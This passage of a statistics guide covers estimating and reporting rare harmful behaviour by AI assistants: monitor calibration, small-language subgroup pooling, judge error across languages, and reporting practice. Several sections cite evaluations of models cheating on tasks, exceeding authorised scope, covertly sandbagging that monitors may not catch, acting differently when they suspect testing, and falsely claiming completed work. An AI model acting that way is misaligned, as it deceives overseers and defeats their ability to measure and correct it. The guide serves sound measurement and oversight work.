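Per-case risk scores can fail in the same ways. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

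Both the hospital and the evaluation method changed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, a form of leakage that could let it "predict" sepsis that doctors had already started treating. Much of the drop may therefore come from using a harder and more useful test.

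Poor results also appeared outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases, with very large differences between sites.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better in a prospective test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records.

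| Version | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 in 2021; 0.65 to 0.84 in 2026 |
| Second, tuned locally | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Even with local tuning, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A single threshold would have caught very different shares of cases across the four systems. Similarly, a developer who copies an alarm threshold from a chat assistant to a coding agent risks catching a very different share of harmful behavior.

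### Monitoring and updating after release

After release, the developer can run the same judge on a fresh random sample every week. The alarm threshold should allow for normal variation between weeks. With 50,000 turns a week and an expected 10 flags, an alarm set at 20 flags would go off by chance about once in 290 weeks if sampling error were the only source of variation. With the week-to-week variation estimated above, it would go off about once in 30 weeks. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in about half of all weeks.

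When the rate rises, the developer can find the cause by changing one thing at a time.

| Check | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| People label samples of old and new turns | The judge's error rates have changed |
| The current system replies to last month's requests | The system has changed |
| Last month's system replies to this month's requests | Users' requests have changed |
| The simulation of the current system disagrees with its live rate | The simulation is unrealistic |

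The live data should gradually replace the forecast. One simple rule combines them on a logarithmic scale, giving the live rate a weight of

w = k / (k + 1/σ²),

where k is the number of flags since release and σ is the standard deviation of past forecasting errors, measured in natural logarithms. A median error of 1.5 times, as OpenAI reports for its simulations, corresponds to a σ of about 0.6 if the errors follow a bell curve, so w is about k/(k + 2.8).

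| Flags since release | Weight on the live rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 100 | 97% |

If the forecast was 20 flags per 100,000 turns and the first 50,000 turns contain 20 flags, the live rate is 40 per 100,000 and the updated estimate is about 37. The forecast soon stops mattering for common behaviours but stays useful for rare ones. The rule is rough at very low counts, and week-to-week variation would reduce the weight on the live rate. The rule also gives the forecast too much weight when the two rates differ greatly. On this bell curve, a 21-fold error would be five standard deviations from zero and should almost never happen, yet one of the 20 categories, calculator hacking, had an error that large. If the live rate is many times the forecast and the flags are genuine, the developer should discard the forecast.

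Per-case scores also need to be checked against new outcomes, but acting on a score can change the outcome. In the 2026 sepsis study, alerts might have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the definition of sepsis, making the model look more accurate. The study found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. With AI agents, acting on scores would probably make a monitor look less accurate. If the monitor stops an agent before it deletes any data, the record shows a high score and no harm. Recalibrating on such records would lower the scores of the most dangerous actions, so people need to judge what each stopped action would have done.

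## Estimates for small subgroups

A developer who wants to know whether an assistant is less safe in one language usually starts with the direct estimate, the rate computed from that language's turns alone. In the invented example, the judge flagged 3 of the 4,000 turns in the less common language, or 75 per 100,000. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 15 to 219 per 100,000. The other languages together had 37 flags in 196,000 turns, or 19 per 100,000. The assistant could therefore be slightly safer in the less common language than in the others, or more than ten times as risky.

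### Why small groups come first and last in rankings

Small groups have the noisiest observed rates, so they tend to appear at both ends of a ranking even when every group has the same true rate. The table is based on an assumed true rate of 20 per 100,000.

| Turns sampled from the group | Chance of no flags | Chance of an observed rate of 60 per 100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 18% |
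| 4,000 | 45% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Suppose the 200,000 turns came from 50 languages with 4,000 turns each, all with this true rate. On average, about 22 languages would have no flags and look safe, while about two would have at least three flags and look nearly four times as risky as they are.

Testing many groups produces false findings for the same reason. If the developer had picked the less common language before seeing any data, three flags would be mild evidence of a problem. If rates were equal across languages, three or more of the 40 flags would fall in that language only 4.6% of the time. But with 50 languages of this size, at least one would have three or more flags 91% of the time.

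The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 5% chance of error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.1% for each of 50 languages. A language with 4,000 turns would then need six flags, or 150 per 100,000, to count as worse than average. A language that size with a true rate of 80 per 100,000, four times the average, would reach six flags only about 10% of the time. Like the Bonferroni correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adds no information about the small groups, but it is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among the groups it reports instead of trying to prevent every false finding.

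A non-significant difference doesn't show that groups are equally safe. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used samples of 5,000 diabetes patients to test a model that predicts hospital readmission. They divided the patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. The false-negative rate did not differ significantly between groups, but the intervals were so wide that the researchers concluded only that the samples were too small.

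### Comparisons between countries and languages

*How SafIs ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) compares unsafe health advice across four countries. The researchers collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 users and identified 15,555 about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the replies on a scale from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored 3 or less. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from the published figures, as if conversations were independent.

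| Country | Health conversations | High-risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 20.5% to 22.5% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 21.1% to 23.5% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 19.2% to 22.1% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 24.2% to 28.5% |

Pakistan seems clearly worse, but these intervals are too narrow because many conversations came from the same users. If each country had the overall average of about 12 health conversations per user, the difference between Pakistan and India would still be statistically significant with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, but not with 0.3. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their p-values as only indicative for this reason. Some of their other groups are much smaller. For example, only 21 Pakistani users were aged 36 or over. The participants were also paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users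 in their countries.

Conversation length could also create a difference between countries. One bad reply makes a whole conversation high-risk, so a country with longer conversations would tend to have a larger share of high-risk conversations even if individual replies were equally safe.

These comparisons are informative mainly because the judge rated so many conversations high-risk. If the rate were 20 per 100,000, Pakistan's 1,579 conversations would contain 0.3 events on average.

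Some published rankings use far less data. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful prompts per language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The paper links this order to how well each language is represented in training data. If the model refused 8 of the 14 prompts in Yoruba and 5 in Igala, the exact intervals would be 29% to 82% and 13% to 65%. The gap between English and Igala is probably real, but the order of the four African languages could easily be due to chance.

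### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines a group's own data with what the other groups suggest. The developer expresses what the other groups suggest as a prior that is worth a certain amount of data. If the prior is worth 4 flags in 20,000 turns, the estimate for the less common language is

(3 + 4) / (4,000 + 20,000) = 29 per 100,000,

with a 95% credible interval of 12 to 54. This is the same as giving the language's own rate of 75 a weight of one-sixth and the prior's rate of 20 a weight of five-sixths. The weight on a language's own rate grows with its sample.

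| Language's own data | Direct estimate per 100,000 | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 flags in 4,000 turns | 0 | 17 |
| 3 flags in 4,000 turns | 75 | 29 |
| 30 flags in 40,000 turns | 75 | 57 |
| 300 flags in 400,000 turns | 75 | 72 |

The estimate falls so far because most languages with three flags in 4,000 turns have that many partly through bad luck. If true rates vary between languages as the prior assumes, languages with this result have an average true rate of 29 per 100,000.

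Many evaluators instead leave small groups out or merge them into an "other" category. Herlihy and colleagues warn that this can hide harms to the people in those groups. Merging the less common language with others that have 4 flags in 20,000 turns gives 29 per 100,000, the same as the partially pooled estimate. But every language in the category then gets that estimate, including any with no flags. With ten times as many turns from every language and the same observed rates, the merged estimate would still be 29, whereas the partially pooled estimate would rise to 57.

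### Estimating how much weight the prior deserves

The prior should have a lot of weight if the groups' true rates are similar and little if they differ widely. Observed rates always vary more than true rates because they include sampling error, so the developer has to subtract the variation expected from chance. Herlihy and colleagues derive this estimate of the variance between true rates:

τ² = [Σ n_g(r_g - r)² - (G - 1)σ²] / (n - Σ n_g²/n).

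Here n_g is the number of turns in group g, r_g is the observed rate in that group, n and r are the same quantities for all turns, and G is the number of groups. The variance of a single turn's score, σ², is close to r when events are rare. If the formula gives a negative τ², the developer sets it to zero and gives every group the same estimate.

For rare events, the prior is worth r/τ² turns. Suppose the invented example has seven languages.

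| Language | Turns | Flags | Direct estimate per 100,000 | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 10 | 12.5 | 14 |
| B | 40,000 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| C | 30,000 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| D | 20,000 | 7 | 35 | 28 |
| E | 16,000 | 3 | 19 | 19 |
| F | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| G (the less common language) | 4,000 | 3 | 75 | 29 |

The first sum in the formula is 0.00275, and chance accounts for 0.0012 of it. Dividing the rest by 151,640 and taking the square root gives a τ of about 10 per 100,000. The prior therefore carries as much weight as 0.0002/0.0001², or 20,000, turns, which would contain 4 flags at the overall rate. After pooling, language G still has the highest estimate, but it is barely higher than those for D and B.

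Seven languages are too few to estimate τ well. If the developer leaves out G and estimates the prior from the other six, the prior carries as much weight as about 49,000 turns of data, and G's estimate falls from 29 to 23 per 100,000. A fully Bayesian model would account for this uncertainty by averaging over plausible values of τ.

### Four methods and their measured gains

Survey statisticians call this problem small area estimation, because they first met it when national surveys had too few respondents in each county or town. The standard approach is the Fay-Herriot model of 1979, which gives a group's direct estimate the weight

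τ² / (τ² + d),

where d is the variance of the direct estimate. For the less common language, τ is 10 and the standard error is about 22 per 100,000, so the weight is 100/(100 + 500), or one-sixth as before. The rest of the weight goes to a prediction, which can be the overall average or something more specific to the group.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, pool per-case risk scores instead of rates. They model how the scores are distributed among cases with and without the event, using effects that groups share, such as those of age and sex. They then simulate many scores for each group and use them to calculate its AUROC, false-positive rate and precision. In all six of their simulated settings, at least one version of the model was more accurate than direct estimates, and the improvement was largest for small groups. However, a version that left out important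 interactions between characteristics was worse than the direct estimate. The method's intervals were also slightly too narrow, and in later tests by Herlihy and colleagues they contained the true value much less often than their nominal level.

Structured regression, Herlihy and colleagues' own method, predicts each group's rate from its characteristics. It has one term for each race, age band and gender, and one for every combination of the three. A penalty on large terms pulls the estimates together, from the direct estimates when there is no penalty to the same rate for every group when the penalty is very large. Cross-validation sets its strength. The method was much more accurate than direct estimation, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower with coverage close to nominal. The simpler pooling formula above was about as accurate, so a developer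 who only needs point estimates may not need the regression.

In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) also build each group's rate from shared effects. Their method sets the amount of pooling by estimating the error from the data, without holding any back. It can also learn from other organisations that use the same AI system and share only each group's average and size. They tested this on an income-prediction model in 50 US states and territories, where it beat direct estimation in all but two and typically halved the error. On 20 speech-recognition tasks, the error was 2 to 3.5 times lower. They did not score groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full dataset, because their true rates were too uncertain.

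Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) combine pooling with a judge in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, first uses predictions for unlabelled cases to improve each group's direct estimate, as in prediction-powered inference, and then applies the Fay-Herriot model. They used it to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 labelled answers per type. Pooling towards the overall average barely reduced the error. Most of the improvement came from using information about each type of task, such as how many earlier models had answered its questions correctly. Using that information in a version that pools related tasks more strongly reduced the error by 28%. On users' ratings of conversations, the best version reduced it by 39%.

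This suggests that a developer should pool each language's estimate towards a prediction for that language, such as its rate under the previous release, when one is available. Basing the prediction on general knowledge is riskier. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little online text. But Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on harmful requests in ten languages, and 22 failed most often in English. Grok models failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Pooling Grok's Bengali rate towards a higher figure, on the assumption that models are less safe in less common languages, would have made the estimate worse.

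None of these four methods has been tested on harms as rare as 20 per 100,000. Rare events are a problem for the Fay-Herriot model because, if a language has no flags, the usual formula gives its direct estimate a variance of zero, and the model then gives that rate of zero full weight. The developer can avoid this by calculating the variance from the overall rate, as Herlihy and colleagues do, or by modelling the counts directly, as in the worked case.

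### Checking which estimate to trust

Pooling can also make estimates worse, so the developer has to compare methods without knowing the true rates. Kawano and colleagues do this with a form of cross-validation.

1. Divide each group's labelled cases at random into five parts.
2. Compute the pooled estimates from four parts and compare them with the direct estimates from the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each part has been the fifth part once, and average the squared differences.
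4. Subtract the part of the average that comes from noise in the direct estimates, with a correction for the fact that all five parts come from one sample.

Without the last step, even a perfect estimate would seem to have a large error, because the direct estimates it is compared with are noisy. In 100 repeated samples of the user ratings, the corrected score estimated the chosen method's error at 1.07 times its true value. The estimate was 4 times the true value with ordinary cross-validation and 2.6 to 3.5 times with separate samples for fitting and testing. All of these approaches except an 80/20 split chose about equally good methods, so the main benefit of the correction is a more accurate estimate of the error.

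For rare harms, this check has the same weakness as resampling. Three flags divided among five parts leave at least two parts with none.

### When pooling hides a real difference

Pooling can hide the one group that is worse off. Suppose the true rate for the less common language is 75 per 100,000. The partially pooled estimate from 4,000 turns would average 29 per 100,000, and in about 97% of samples the whole credible interval would lie below 75. Under the prior, only about one language in 5,000 has a rate that high. The method's intervals can therefore contain the true rate for 95% of languages overall and still nearly always miss it for this one. Khodak and colleagues warn that their own method is biased towards showing less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is.

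The simplest safeguard is to publish the direct and pooled estimates together. For example, a paper could report that one language had 3 flags in 4,000 turns, with a direct estimate of 75 per 100,000 (15 to 219) and a pooled estimate of 29 per 100,000 (12 to 54). Readers can then see that the lower estimate comes mostly from other languages' data.

The developer should also check whether the group fits the model. Under a prior estimated from the other six languages, a language of this size would have three or more flags about 5% of the time. That is weak evidence of a problem, because G is the most extreme of the seven languages. Miller and colleagues run a similar check on every group and return to the direct estimate when the model fits badly. A check that averages over all groups is less useful here. Kawano and colleagues, for example, weight errors by traffic, so a language with 2% of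 the traffic hardly affects the score.

Another option is a prior that allows for exceptions. A particular request may be harder for models to handle safely in one language than its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty would predict. Zhang and colleagues estimate this extra difficulty with a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most of the estimates almost to zero but leaves large, well-supported ones nearly unchanged.

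In the invented example, the developer could give each language a 5% chance of belonging to a high-risk class with an average rate of 100 per 100,000. If rates in that class follow an exponential distribution, this would raise the estimate for a language with 3 flags in 4,000 turns from 29 to 35 per 100,000. With 30 flags in 40,000 turns, the estimate would rise from 57 to 69. Allowing for exceptions therefore helps mostly when a group has enough data to show that it is an exception.

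### Where to take extra samples

Only more data from the language can show whether its rate of harmful behavior is higher. A random sample of traffic includes each language in proportion to its use, which is nearly ideal for estimating the overall rate but poor for estimating rates in languages with little traffic. The table shows three ways of dividing 200,000 turns among the seven languages, with standard errors per 100,000 turns, assuming a true rate of 20 per 100,000 in every language.

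| Division of turns | Turns from the smallest language | Standard error, smallest language | Standard error, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 4,000 | 22 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the square root of traffic | 11,600 | 13 | 3.4 |
| Equal | 28,600 | 8 | 4.1 |

The square-root rule is probably the best default here, because it cuts the smallest language's standard error by about 40% and raises the overall standard error by only 7%. Whenever the samples aren't proportional to traffic, the developer has to weight each language's rate by its share of real traffic to get the overall rate. With equal samples and no weights, the smallest language would count for 14% of the result instead of 2%.

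If the developer became suspicious of a language because it topped the ranking, the original flags are a biased test of that suspicion, so a fair test needs new turns. In 20,000 new turns, the chance of nine or more flags is 2% if the true rate is 20 per 100,000, 41% if it is 40, and 96% if it is 75. Ruling out a doubling from 20 to 40 per 100,000 therefore takes a larger sample.

The extra turns must be sampled at random within the language. Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample in which replies rejected by users were about twice as likely to be labeled as other replies. Adding more labels did not remove the bias in the estimates of user satisfaction, and interval coverage fell further below 95% as the sample grew. Adding conversations that users have complained about would bias a harm rate in the same way.

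### Ranking and calibration within a group

A risk model can rank turns well overall but badly in one language. Three harmful turns from that language are too few for a useful direct check of the ranking. Reducing the standard error of an AUROC near 0.79 to 0.05 would take about 30 harmful turns, which would require about 150,000 turns from that language if 20 in every 100,000 are harmful. Model-based metrics can reduce this uncertainty by assuming that scores behave similarly across languages, but the developer is partly trying to test that assumption.

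The false-alarm rate is much easier to check because it depends only on harmless turns. If a threshold wrongly flags 40 of 4,000 harmless turns in the language, the exact interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.7% to 1.4%. A developer can therefore tell whether a monitor too often interrupts speakers of a small language long before knowing how well it catches harmful turns.

Another useful test is to leave out a whole language when building the predictive model. Zhang and colleagues predicted whether an AI model would respond safely to a harmful request. Their AUROC was 0.939 when they held out random combinations of model, request and language, and 0.875 when they held out all the data for one language. Predictions based on each language's past failure rate fell to chance level in the second test, because the held-out language had no past rate. A developer about to launch in a new language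 should expect an AUROC closer to 0.875 than to 0.939.

The developer can still check calibration by comparing observed with expected events. Suppose the model's predicted risks for the 4,000 turns add up to 0.8 and the judge flags three turns. The ratio is 3.75, with an interval of 0.8 to 11. That interval includes 1, so the model may or may not underestimate risk in this language. Pooling with a prior worth 4 observed and 4 expected events changes the ratio to 7/4.8, or about 1.5. Multiplying the language's predicted risks by 1.5 would be a more cautious correction than multiplying by 3.75.

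### Judges that err more in some languages

All of these estimates assume that the judge works equally well in every language. Suppose the true rate is 11 per 100,000 everywhere and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, but its false-positive rate is 65 per 100,000 in the less common language instead of 10. By the usual correction formula, the flagged rate in that language would be about 75 per 100,000, which matches the observed rate. Pooling would not reveal this, because it treats differences in the judge's errors as differences in the assistant's behaviour.

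Judges vary in accuracy between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test in which government AI safety institutes compared one judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. Such errors would make the assistant look safest in the languages where the judge is least accurate.

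Some of the variation has other causes. Most languages had few annotators, so each annotator's strictness could affect the results. The Cantonese test also left out jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, judges typically agreed with people on more than 85% of replies but did notably worse in Igbo.

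Changing the judge can change which language looks worse. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares two judges on the same replies from Llama-3-8B, about 315 per language.

| Language | Unsafe according to GPT-4o | Unsafe according to Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 8 |
| Thai | 32 | 32 |
| Korean | 34 | 49 |
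| Swahili | 129 | 133 |

Korean and Thai have about the same unsafe rate when GPT-4o is the judge, but Korean's rate is about 50% higher than Thai's when Claude is the judge. In Swahili, the treatment of invalid replies affects the unsafe rate more than the choice of judge does. GPT-4o classified 94 of the 311 Swahili replies as invalid, so the unsafe rate based on its labels is 41% of all replies but 59% of valid ones.

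Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds substantial disagreement between judges across languages and questions whether a "jury" of them is valid in multilingual tests. Human checks are often too small to show how accurate a judge is in each language. Zhang and colleagues had people check 300 replies and found 93% to 97% agreement with the judge on whether a reply was safe, but only 30 of the replies were in each language. If the judge were right on 29 of 30 in one language, its accuracy there could still be anywhere from 83% to nearly 100%. Native speakers checked three of the languages, and the researchers relied on Google Translate for others.

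Translated test prompts can also create false differences. Zhang and colleagues found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translated prompts that native speakers rated. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it up.

For the less common language, the easiest useful check is to have fluent speakers read the three flagged turns. If one is a false alarm, the direct estimate falls from 75 to 50 per 100,000. By contrast, showing that the judge's false-positive rate is below 65 per 100,000 would take about 4,600 hand-labelled harmless turns with no false flags, which is more than the sample contains. The speakers also need to read some unflagged turns, because a low flagged rate in a language may only mean that the judge works poorly in that language.

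## Writing up the estimate

Readers of a published rate also need to know how accurate the judge was, how the developer picked the turns and how many turns came from each language, so that they can work out what the rate applies to and how wrong it could be.

### What to include

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Target quantity: behaviour, system, unit, population and period | Two rates with the same name can measure different things. |
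| Number of events and number of cases | Readers can calculate an interval themselves or combine the result with other data. |
| Sampling method | A random sample of traffic supports a claim about ordinary use, but a set of difficult prompts doesn't. |
| Judge, its version and its measured errors | When harm is rare, false flags can make up much of the rate. |
| Interval, confidence level and method | "20 ± 3" could mean one standard error or a 95% interval, and the two differ by a factor of two. |
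| Results on later data, and the date of any forecast | A forecast from before release is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. |
| Events and cases in each subgroup | A low overall rate can hide a high rate among a small group of users. |
| Known gaps | Readers may otherwise assume that the rate covers users or products that the developer left out. |

Omitting the target quantity probably causes the most confusion. In late 2026, two organisations published cheating rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The security startup Gray Swan put the rate at 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put it at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both figures could be right, because the tests use different tasks, but neither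 measures how often Opus cheats in ordinary work.

Units are also easy to lose when people repeat a figure. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the model most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in outside content, and was compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If 2.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks succeeds, the rate per attack is only about 0.16%, and quoting 2.3% as the rate per attack would overstate it by a factor of about 15.

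### A sample report

The developer in the invented example could summarise the results in one sentence: "Our assistant is truthful about its work 99.98% of the time."

The arithmetic is right, since the judge left 199,960 of the 200,000 turns unflagged. But an unflagged turn may still be untruthful, and half of the flagged turns were harmless. The denominator is also misleading, because most turns make no claim about finished work and so can't contain a false one. If only 5% of turns make such a claim, the share of those claims that are false is 20 times the rate per turn. The sentence also leaves out the period covered and the less common language.

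A better report would start with a table like this one. For this example, we assume that people confirmed two of the three flags in the less common language and also read 3,000 random unflagged turns.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of assistant turns that falsely claim completed work, for one release in one month |
| Sample | 200,000 turns, each picked at random from all the assistant's traffic |
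| Flags | 40 from the judge, of which people confirmed 20 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90 of 100 known harmful turns |
| Estimated rate | 11 per 100,000 turns |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of 7 to 17 per 100,000 (Clopper-Pearson, treating the 90% sensitivity as exact) |
| Systematic error | The rate would be 20 per 100,000 if the judge catches only half of the harmful turns in real traffic |
| Check for misses | None in 3,000 unflagged turns, which leaves room for up to 100 more per 100,000 |
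| Less common language | 2 confirmed in 4,000 turns: 50 per 100,000 (95% interval 6 to 181), before allowing for misses |
| Later data | None yet; the judge's weekly flags were 7, 6, 16 and 11 |

A paragraph can then explain which uncertainties matter most:

> During the month, the assistant falsely claimed to have completed work in about 11 of every 100,000 turns. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 7 to 17. Cases the judge missed could add more uncertainty than sampling does. The judge caught 90 of 100 known cases, but cases in real traffic may be harder to recognise. If it catches only half of those, the rate is about 20 per 100,000. A check of 3,000 unflagged turns found no misses but was too small to rule out a much higher rate. The rate may also be higher in the less common language, but two confirmed cases there are too few to tell. Weekly counts varied, so next month's rate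 could fall outside the interval.

The paragraph reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately because a larger sample would reduce only the sampling error. Combining them into one interval would require knowing how likely different catch rates are, such as the judge catching 90% of harmful turns or only 50%. A developer with a large random check set can estimate this and should include it in the interval. This developer has only 100 known cases, which may not be typical, so a combined interval would depend largely on a guess.

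### Choosing numbers and words

For rare events, rates per 100,000 are easier to read than percentages. The flagged and corrected rates in the example are 0.02% and 0.011%, and a writer copying them could easily drop a zero. "One in 9,000" is clear alone but awkward in comparisons, because one in 9,000 is a lower rate than one in 5,000. Percentages work better for common events and small samples. Writing 2 failures in 50 prompts as "4,000 per 100,000" would suggest a much larger test.

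A report that gives a relative change should also give the rates before and after it. In its 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations. The post doesn't give the rate before or after the update, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% of replies or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The post also reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, with a sample of 677. Because it doesn't give the number of undesired replies from each model, readers can't calculate an interval for the 39%.

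A count of zero should appear as "none observed in n", where n is the number of cases, rather than as "0%" or "does not occur". OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra went beyond its authorised scope in "0% of cases" in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the number of cases. No events in 50 cases would be consistent with a rate of up to 6%, whereas no events in 1,000 would limit it to 0.3%. Either way, the result applies only to that test, since Astra did attack out-of-scope targets in the UK AI Security Institute's challenges.

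Rounding should match the uncertainty. A corrected rate of 11.1 per 100,000 suggests more precision than an interval of 7 to 17 can support, so 11 or "about 10" is better. The counts should stay exact so readers can redo the calculation. Rounding too far also loses information. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because that figure has only one significant digit, the unrounded value could have been anywhere from 5 to 15 per 100,000, a threefold range even without sampling error.

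Words such as "rare" and "unlikely" need numerical definitions, because different fields use them differently. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect occurs in between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and a "very rare" one in fewer than 1 in 10,000. On that scale, the example's estimate of 11 per 100,000 is rare, but the lower end of its interval is very rare. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for any probability up to 1%. That range is too wide here, because rates of 10 and 900 per 100,000 would get the same label.

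A developer should give a range when the answer depends on an assumption that nobody has tested. In the example, "11 to 20 per 100,000, depending on whether the judge catches 90% or 50% of harmful turns" is more honest than reporting only one of the two figures. The developer should explain that the ends of the range come from different assumptions, so that readers don't mistake it for a 95% interval.

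Sometimes it is better not to give a rate. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch Astra covertly sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A detector whose sensitivity may be close to zero can't support an estimate of how often Astra sandbags. Apollo Research's low misbehaviour rates for Astra have a similar problem, because the model so often suspected that it was being tested. The evaluator can still publish the raw counts and explain why they don't support an estimate of the rate in real use.

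OpenAI states that its deployment simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Below that limit, writing "too rare for this method to measure" is more accurate than giving a numerical rate.

### How four recent publications compare

| Publication | What it supplies | What readers still lack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra system card, simulated coding tasks (September 2026) | Severity scale, number of flags and tasks, and the same counts for the previous model | A rate for customers' tasks |
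| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launch figures in the press (December 2026) | Rates for many models on the same test, and the number of scenarios | Number of runs, and intervals |
| OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations (October 2025) | Rates per user and per message, and a warning about measurement error | Sample size, intervals and measured detection errors for those rates |
| OpenAI's summary of its deployment simulations (June 2026) | Population, dates, number of conversations, typical forecasting error and known limits | Measured judge errors, and results by language or user group |

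The Astra card shows how much the counts help. Its overview says that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol, which isn't enough to calculate an interval. The detailed figures are 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. If the flags are independent, the exact 95% intervals are 43 to 88 per 100,000 for Astra and 106 to 169 for Sol. The difference is then unlikely to be due to chance, although the judge's errors could bias both rates. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, so the rates may not apply to customers.

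Gray Swan's figures are harder to assess from the news coverage. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The uncertainty in that rate depends on the number of runs. One cheating run in 125 would give an exact interval of 0.02% to 4.4%, while eight in 1,000 would give 0.3% to 1.6%. Allowing for repeated runs of the same scenario would probably widen both intervals.

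In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) gave a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a group of leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. The lowest figure is slightly below the one in the press. The announcement lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two figures may describe different models or different versions of the data. Exact counts for each model would show which explanation is right. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and makes its results available, so outsiders can check its figures more easily than most figures from developers.

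For sensitive conversations, the unreported detection errors matter most. OpenAI says in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of cases, but it doesn't report how many. Wrongly flagging 5 messages per 100,000 would account for half of a rate of 0.01%. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were rating the model's replies, so this doesn't show how well OpenAI detects users in distress. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a later rise or fall could reflect a new definition rather than a change in users.

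The June 2026 summary is the most complete of the four, partly because OpenAI could check its forecasts against real traffic. But one sentence on forecasting errors is ambiguous. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, then adds that tail errors "can be roughly 10x larger", which could mean a factor of about 10 or about 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 in the full paper was a factor of 21. Publishing the largest error next to the median would have been clearer.

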